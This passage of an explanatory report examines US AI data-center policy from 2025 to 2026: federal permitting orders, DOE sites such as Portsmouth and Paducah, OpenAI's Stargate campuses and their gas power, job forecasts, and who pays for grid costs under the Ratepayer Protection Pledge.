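Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, after it had been in force for just over six months. He did so in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order covers data centers that add more than 100 MW of power demand for AI, and projects that make or supply what those data centers need. Most of its benefits go to "qualifying projects". A project can qualify if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, commits at least $500 million, protects national security, or is designated by a Cabinet secretary.

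| | Biden's order | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | At least three Defense and three Energy sites, if possible, with dates for leasing and construction | Energy and Interior offer sites; Defense leases land on military bases; no dates for construction |
| Permit timetables | Permitting agencies designate dedicated staff | The Permitting Council may publish schedules and move eligible projects into FAST-41 |
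| Environmental review | Agencies look for exemptions for work on federal sites | Agencies look for exemptions for qualifying projects on any land |
| Nationwide permits | The Army Corps applies existing general permits on federal sites | The Army reviews whether data centers need a permit of their own |
| Power | New clean power to match demand | No clean-power requirement; gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment all qualify for help |
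| Labor | Wages, apprenticeships and union agreements count in the selection | No labor terms |
| Costs | Developers pay | The Commerce Department launches an initiative to provide financial support |

The exemptions from environmental review, called categorical exclusions, let agencies skip the longer studies for types of action that normally have no significant environmental effect. Biden had also wanted more of them. Trump went further by exempting some federal financial help from review. If a loan, grant or other aid pays for less than half of a project, agencies presume that it doesn't give the government enough control to require a review under the National Environmental Policy Act.

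Trump's financial support could include loans, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. The purchase agreements resemble the backstop OpenAI requested in November 2024, although this does not show that OpenAI's request led to them.

Trump gave the Army 180 days, until January 19, 2026, to decide whether data-center work needed a specific nationwide permit. This went further than the Corps's agreement in September 2024 to look through its existing permits, but it still required only a review, not a new permit. Both administrations' plans included FAST-41 and nationwide permits, but both tools were older than the Task Force, and Trump's officials did not need its work to find them.

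### Federal sites in 2026

The search for federal sites continued after the change of president. In April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the Energy Department identified 16 possible locations, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). It then chose four where it would invite private developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. But the largest project is at a fifth site, a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

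| Site | Planned data center | Status of the land | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 10 GW | Department still completing the lease in August 2026 | Ceremony in March 2026; work expected to begin that year |
| Paducah | 1.8 GW | Department still completing the lease in August 2026 | Completion expected in 2031 or 2032 |
| Savannah River | 1 GW | Developer chosen for lease talks in July 2026 | No date announced |
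| Oak Ridge | None | Proposals turned down for now | None |

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) introduced the Ohio project on March 20. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, plans a 10 GW data center and 10 GW of new generating capacity, including at least 9.2 GW of gas. Japan is due to provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement.

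Cabinet secretaries and company representatives broke ground that day, as pictured in the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). The ceremony did not mean that construction was under way, because the department's announcement gave only 2026 as the start date.

The status of the lease was also unclear. In a March fact sheet, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that it "is leasing" the land to a company affiliated with SB Energy. But in late August it was still working to complete and sign the Ohio and Kentucky leases, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. By then, Axios had reported in *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) that OpenAI would lease a data center for ten years, which SB Energy will build on private land and former enrichment property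 in Ohio. OpenAI's lease is for the finished building and is separate from the government's lease of the land.

In July 2026, the Department of Energy announced a project of more than $100 billion at Paducah. The investment firm Brookfield would develop the data center, and NextEra would build 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of battery storage. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the completion date and forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

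Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reported that the partners had signed an agreement. This agreement was not the final contract. NextEra Energy's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026), the partners' press release, gives a completion date of 2032 and describes the project as "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation". Kentucky's utility regulator also has to approve the power agreement. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026) nevertheless described the 785 acres as "leased land" in early August.

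The partners advertise 4.6 GW of "dedicated generation" at Paducah, but that total includes batteries, which only store electricity. The gas plants would produce up to 2 GW, slightly more than the campus could use. It is unclear whether the full $100 billion is for Paducah, because Brookfield's chief executive called the site "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure". OpenAI's 2024 study estimated that $100 billion would pay for a 5 GW campus.

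The job forecasts are lower than that study's assumption of 80 permanent employees per 100 MW. Paducah's 600 jobs work out to about 33 per 100 MW, and the 2,000 or more expected in Ohio to about 20. The projects' promoters made these forecasts and have little reason to understate them, so OpenAI's staffing estimate now looks high for very large sites.

Neither project, as announced, would have met Biden's clean-power terms, since both rely on gas and the announcements do not mention carbon capture. Paducah's completion date is also at least three years after Biden's 2027 target. The principle that developers should pay has fared better. The department sought projects for Paducah that were "solely funded by the applicants", according to Nuclear News' *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* (2025). Both projects also follow Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies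 promise to cover the cost of their power, though Tamborrino describes the pledge as nonbinding.

Former nuclear sites have land and power lines but are also polluted. The department expects cleanup at Paducah to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). In Ohio, SB Energy has agreed to pay for faster cleanup.

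Savannah River is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center with 2 GW of on-site generation. Gas would supply the power at first, followed by advanced nuclear reactors.

In October 2025 the department requested proposals for two parcels at Oak Ridge, one partly inside the Manhattan Project National Historical Park. It received some by the December deadline but has turned them down for now. A department spokesman told Pounds that the department was concentrating on Ohio and Kentucky but had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later. The two surrounding counties have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge.

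## Have data centers of that size been built, and who supplies and pays for the power?

No company has built a 5 GW data center, the size OpenAI described in 2024. The largest known AI data center has roughly a third of that power. OpenAI has agreed to lease an Ohio campus twice as large as the one it described, but in early November 2026 the site was cleared land without foundations. Most of the new power planned for OpenAI's largest campuses will come from natural gas. Technology companies have promised to pay for their own supply, but the promise is voluntary, and data centers have already helped raise household power bills in one large region.

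### The largest sites so far

OpenAI is building most of its capacity through Stargate, its data-center program with SoftBank, Oracle and other partners. They announced it in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture. They aim to build 10 GW of US capacity by 2029, according to POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*.

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company documents. It ranks them by IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment usually add 20% to 40% to that, so a site that draws 5 GW in total would have about 3.6 to 4.2 GW of IT power.

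The largest site in Epoch AI's directory is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and has 1,246 MW of IT power. The ranking is close and changes quickly. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, put Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, behind the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW. About 80% of Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even if Colossus 2 were 1.4 times as large as estimated, it would have less than half the IT power of a 5 GW campus.

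OpenAI's main sites are:

| Campus | IT power now | Planned IT power | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 824 MW | Grid and an on-site gas plant |
| Stargate Frontier, Shackelford County, Texas | Under construction | 1,400 MW | On-site gas engines, no grid connection |
| Santa Teresa, New Mexico | Under construction | 1,750 MW by the end of 2028 | On-site fuel cells |
| Pike County, Ohio | Land cleared | About 8,000 MW by 2032 | Existing grid at first, then new gas plants |

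Work at Abilene began in May 2024, before the White House meeting. The first of its eight buildings was running by late September 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the last two started up around November 1, 2026. The whole campus therefore took about 29 months. Bloomberg reported in March that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a plan to expand the campus from 1.2 GW of total power to 2 GW because of financing complications and changes in OpenAI's demand forecasts.

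Abilene's cost can also be used to check OpenAI's 2024 estimate of $100 billion for 5 GW. Epoch puts the campus's capital cost at $31.2 billion, which scales to about $135 billion for 5 GW of total power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects a cost of $66.3 billion, which scales to almost the same figure. On these estimates OpenAI's forecast was about a quarter too low, which is reasonably close given that no one had yet built a 1 GW site.

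No campus in Epoch's ranking of planned sites reaches 5 GW. The largest is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. Epoch lists a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion, which may be why the Ohio campus does not appear.

### The 10 GW campus in Ohio

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease the campus SB Energy is developing in Pike County, on private and federal land at and around the former Portsmouth uranium plant. The lease runs for 20 years, not the ten that Axios reported.

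The widely reported 10 GW is the campus's total planned power. OpenAI has contracted for 8,024 MW of IT power, in phases from 2028 to 2032, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article based largely on SB Energy's securities filings. OpenAI will pay only for capacity that SB Energy, the developer, has finished, so SB Energy and its lenders need some assurance that OpenAI will still be able to pay years from now.

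If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, Nvidia would generally cover the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers by selling the property or finding another tenant. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that Nvidia's obligation is capped at $105 billion and covers the first 4.25 GW of IT power. In 2024 OpenAI had asked the government to take on some of investors' risk in energy projects. Nvidia is taking on a similar risk in Ohio, where it will sell the chips if the campus goes ahead.

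Satellite images taken between October 27 and November 10 show cleared land near the first two building sites. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, mostly through existing equipment owned by the utility AEP. Everything after that depends on projects at much earlier stages:

- **First gas plant (1.77 GW):** Ohio's siting board has scheduled hearings for December 10 and January 6. The developer hopes to start construction in early 2027 and begin operating in phases from the third quarter of 2028.
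- **Second gas plant (5 GW):** the developer had not yet filed a full application in mid-November.
- **Gas pipeline:** nobody had applied to build it by November 12.
- **Transmission line (about 50 miles):** AEP has chosen a route and filed a settlement with the siting board, with conditions that include a study by the regional grid operator, PJM.

SB Energy also told investors in November that the gas plants were "not yet financed or constructed" and that it had no agreement with any government body on funding them. The $33.3 billion from Japan is therefore still only expected.

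Dominguez, the Constellation executive who called OpenAI's plan infeasible in 2024, has so far been right about timing. If SB Energy adds capacity at an even pace between 2028 and 2032, the Ohio campus would pass 5 GW of total power around 2030, six years after the White House meeting. That assumes the gas plants, pipeline and transmission line are all finished on time. Dominguez's view that building five to seven such sites was technically impossible remains untested, because OpenAI has contracted for only one and has spread the rest of its US growth across smaller campuses.

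### Clean-energy promises and gas engines

Developers are building some of the largest AI campuses with their own gas plants, two years after the hyperscalers reaffirmed their net-zero and clean-energy commitments at the White House.

Vantage Data Centers is building ten data centers on 1,200 acres at Stargate Frontier, one of OpenAI's sites. OpenAI will use them through Oracle. On November 19, 2026, Texas allowed the power company VoltaGrid to install 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW … Plant* (Thomas, 2026), a newsletter from the data firm Cleanview. VoltaGrid's first permit covered only 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs.

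The engines are small for a power plant. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists up to 250 engines of 3.22 MW and up to 370 of 4.80 MW, in ten blocks. Their total capacity is well above the roughly 2 GW needed to run and cool 1.4 GW of computing. Some surplus makes sense because Vantage has announced no plan to connect the campus to the grid, which could otherwise supply power when engines failed or needed maintenance.

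Those commitments did not cover OpenAI, and Oracle was not at the meeting. Amazon and Microsoft did attend, and both have similar projects in Texas. Thomas names Amazon's GW Ranch among the few on-site plants larger than Frontier's. He also reports that state commissioners will vote December 16 on requests for hearings about a plant Chevron plans for Microsoft.

A company can power a site with gas and still meet a net-zero commitment, since companies often count clean energy they buy elsewhere. The hyperscalers have kept buying clean energy. Meta has announced deals for 6.6 GW of nuclear power by 2035, and Google is backing the restart of a nuclear plant in Iowa. Stargate's Wisconsin campus is due to get dedicated solar power and batteries. The commitments therefore still influence what companies buy, but gas has become the main power source for several of the largest new campuses.

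Developers have chosen gas engines in large part for speed. POWER Magazine cites estimates of five to seven years for new connections to the main Texas grid, whereas Vantage hoped to open Frontier's first building about a year after clearing the land. Officials in 2024 were right that grid connections would delay data centers. Developers have responded partly by avoiding the grid, which gas engines let them do sooner than new reactors would. EPRI's modeling suggests that companies nationwide will add 6.6 to 13.7 GW of gas capacity a year through 2030, compared with a recent average of 5.7 GW.

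### Fewer permanent jobs than OpenAI assumed

In 2024, OpenAI assumed 80 permanent employees per 100 MW, which would mean 8,000 at the Ohio campus. It now expects 2,500 there, or 25 per 100 MW of total power and 31 per 100 MW of IT power. The forecast for Paducah is similar, at about 33 per 100 MW.

These are promises for unbuilt sites, while Virginia's ratio of about 160 comes from operating data centers, most of them much smaller. If the Ohio forecast is right, OpenAI's staffing assumption was about three times too high for a campus of this kind, and its totals for the wider economy were also too high.

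The jobs in Ohio should at least pay well. A draft agreement between Pike County and SB Energy gives an expected average salary of about $110,000 (Pike County, 2026). Between March and August, the developers raised their forecast for permanent jobs from over 2,000 to 2,500, and for construction jobs from over 10,000 to 35,000. The 35,000 construction jobs would be spread over six years, not all at the same time.

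### Who pays for the power

The federal government's main response to worries about household bills, which critics of the meeting had raised in their October 2024 letter, came on March 4, 2026, when Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies agreed to:

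- build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers;
- pay for all the power lines and other grid upgrades that the data centers require;
- pay for that power and infrastructure even if they end up not using the electricity;
- make backup generators available to the grid in emergencies.

The third commitment matters because a utility that builds a power plant for a data center has to recover the cost from other customers if the data center closes or never opens. But the pledge is voluntary, and POWER Magazine found no penalties, independent audits or method for deciding whether a company has paid enough.

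On July 23, Trump widened the pledge to 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, and said that household bills would "actually come down". Boak and Daly (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that it was unclear whether consumers would see real savings. By then, Congress was working on legislation with a similar aim, according to *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026).

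Whether data centers have raised bills depends largely on the region. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, found that average US residential rates had roughly kept pace with inflation over the previous five years. It attributed the largest increases to causes other than data centers, such as wildfire spending in California. The finding needs some caution because a utility trade group paid for the analysis, and utilities benefit from selling power to data centers.

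The same analysis found an exception in PJM's territory, which covers all or part of 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The auction price rose by 833% in one year and another 22% the next, partly because PJM expected so much demand from data centers. Many utilities in Maryland and Pennsylvania own no power plants and pass this cost straight to customers. Residential rates in those states rose by 18.4% and 17.5% in the year to October 2025, the largest increases in the country. Customers of Dominion Energy, which owns power plants, saw little change even though the auction price in their zone rose almost as much. This evidence is more persuasive because it runs against the interests of the group that funded the analysis, though data centers were not the only cause of the increases.

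The pledge does not fully protect other customers from higher bills. Everyone in a PJM zone pays the same capacity price, so a technology company can pay for its own plants and power lines and still raise its neighbors' bills if demand grows faster than supply. PJM's latest auction fell 6,600 MW short of its reserve target. The Ohio campus is in PJM's territory, and its effect on other customers will depend on whether the new gas plants open as quickly as the data centers. Anthropic, which did not sign the pledge, promised in February to cover price increases caused by its demand until new supply arrives, although it was still working out how to do this at data centers it leases.

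Large customers can also lower other people's bills if they pay a big enough share of the grid's fixed costs. An agreement between Amazon and an Indiana utility is projected to save customers about $1 billion over 15 years. State rules secure such terms more reliably than individual agreements. By November 2025, utilities in 34 states had adopted or proposed 66 special tariffs and service rules for very large customers, and regulators had approved 36 of them.

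Off-grid campuses such as Frontier avoid most of these effects on electricity bills, but they run on gas. In 2024 the administration wanted both clean power and low bills, but so far the fastest way to protect bills has often made the power dirtier.

Local governments also bear part of the cost through tax exemptions. Pike County proposes to exempt each Ohio building from real property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay schools and local agencies $1.5 billion if it completes all 17 planned buildings. It would owe $120 million of that even if none opened. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much tax the buildings would otherwise generate.

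### Voters and OpenAI's new commitments

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, after campaigning for limits on data-center construction. Voters also approved dozens of ballot measures to restrict AI infrastructure, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). The ballot measures are clearer evidence of opposition than the congressional results, since people choose candidates for many reasons.

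The conflict was especially sharp in Texas. In September, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered the state's environmental regulator to pause permits for data centers. He then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a longer pause. Two weeks after the vote, the state began approving permits again (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). It approved Frontier's permit two days later. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and has said she cannot stop data centers that already have permits. Cleanview estimates that Texas could approve another 4 to 8 GW of on-site gas plants before she takes office.

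OpenAI published new commitments on November 5, two days after the elections. It repeated a January promise to pay in full for its electricity and grid upgrades, and added several others:

- financial guarantees to protect other customers if it cancels or delays a project;
- lower power use when demand on the grid is high;
- no nondisclosure agreements with local officials, apart from narrow protections for security and trade secrets;
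- construction plans and noise forecasts published before building starts;
- a public agreement for each site, with yearly updates.

OpenAI's promise to cut power use at peak times partly addresses de Vries's 2024 question about which grids could spare a city's worth of power around the clock. A data center that can reduce its demand on the few days when the grid is most strained needs less spare capacity. How much this helps will depend on how far and how often OpenAI is willing to cut back.

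OpenAI also asked lawmakers to require all developers to take on some of these duties, including paying for their own electricity and limiting nondisclosure agreements. In 2024 it had mainly asked for public money, guarantees and faster permits. It still wants incentives, now for companies that use less power at peak times. An early test will come in Pike County, which published its draft terms on November 18 and asked residents to comment before it signs a final agreement with SB Energy.
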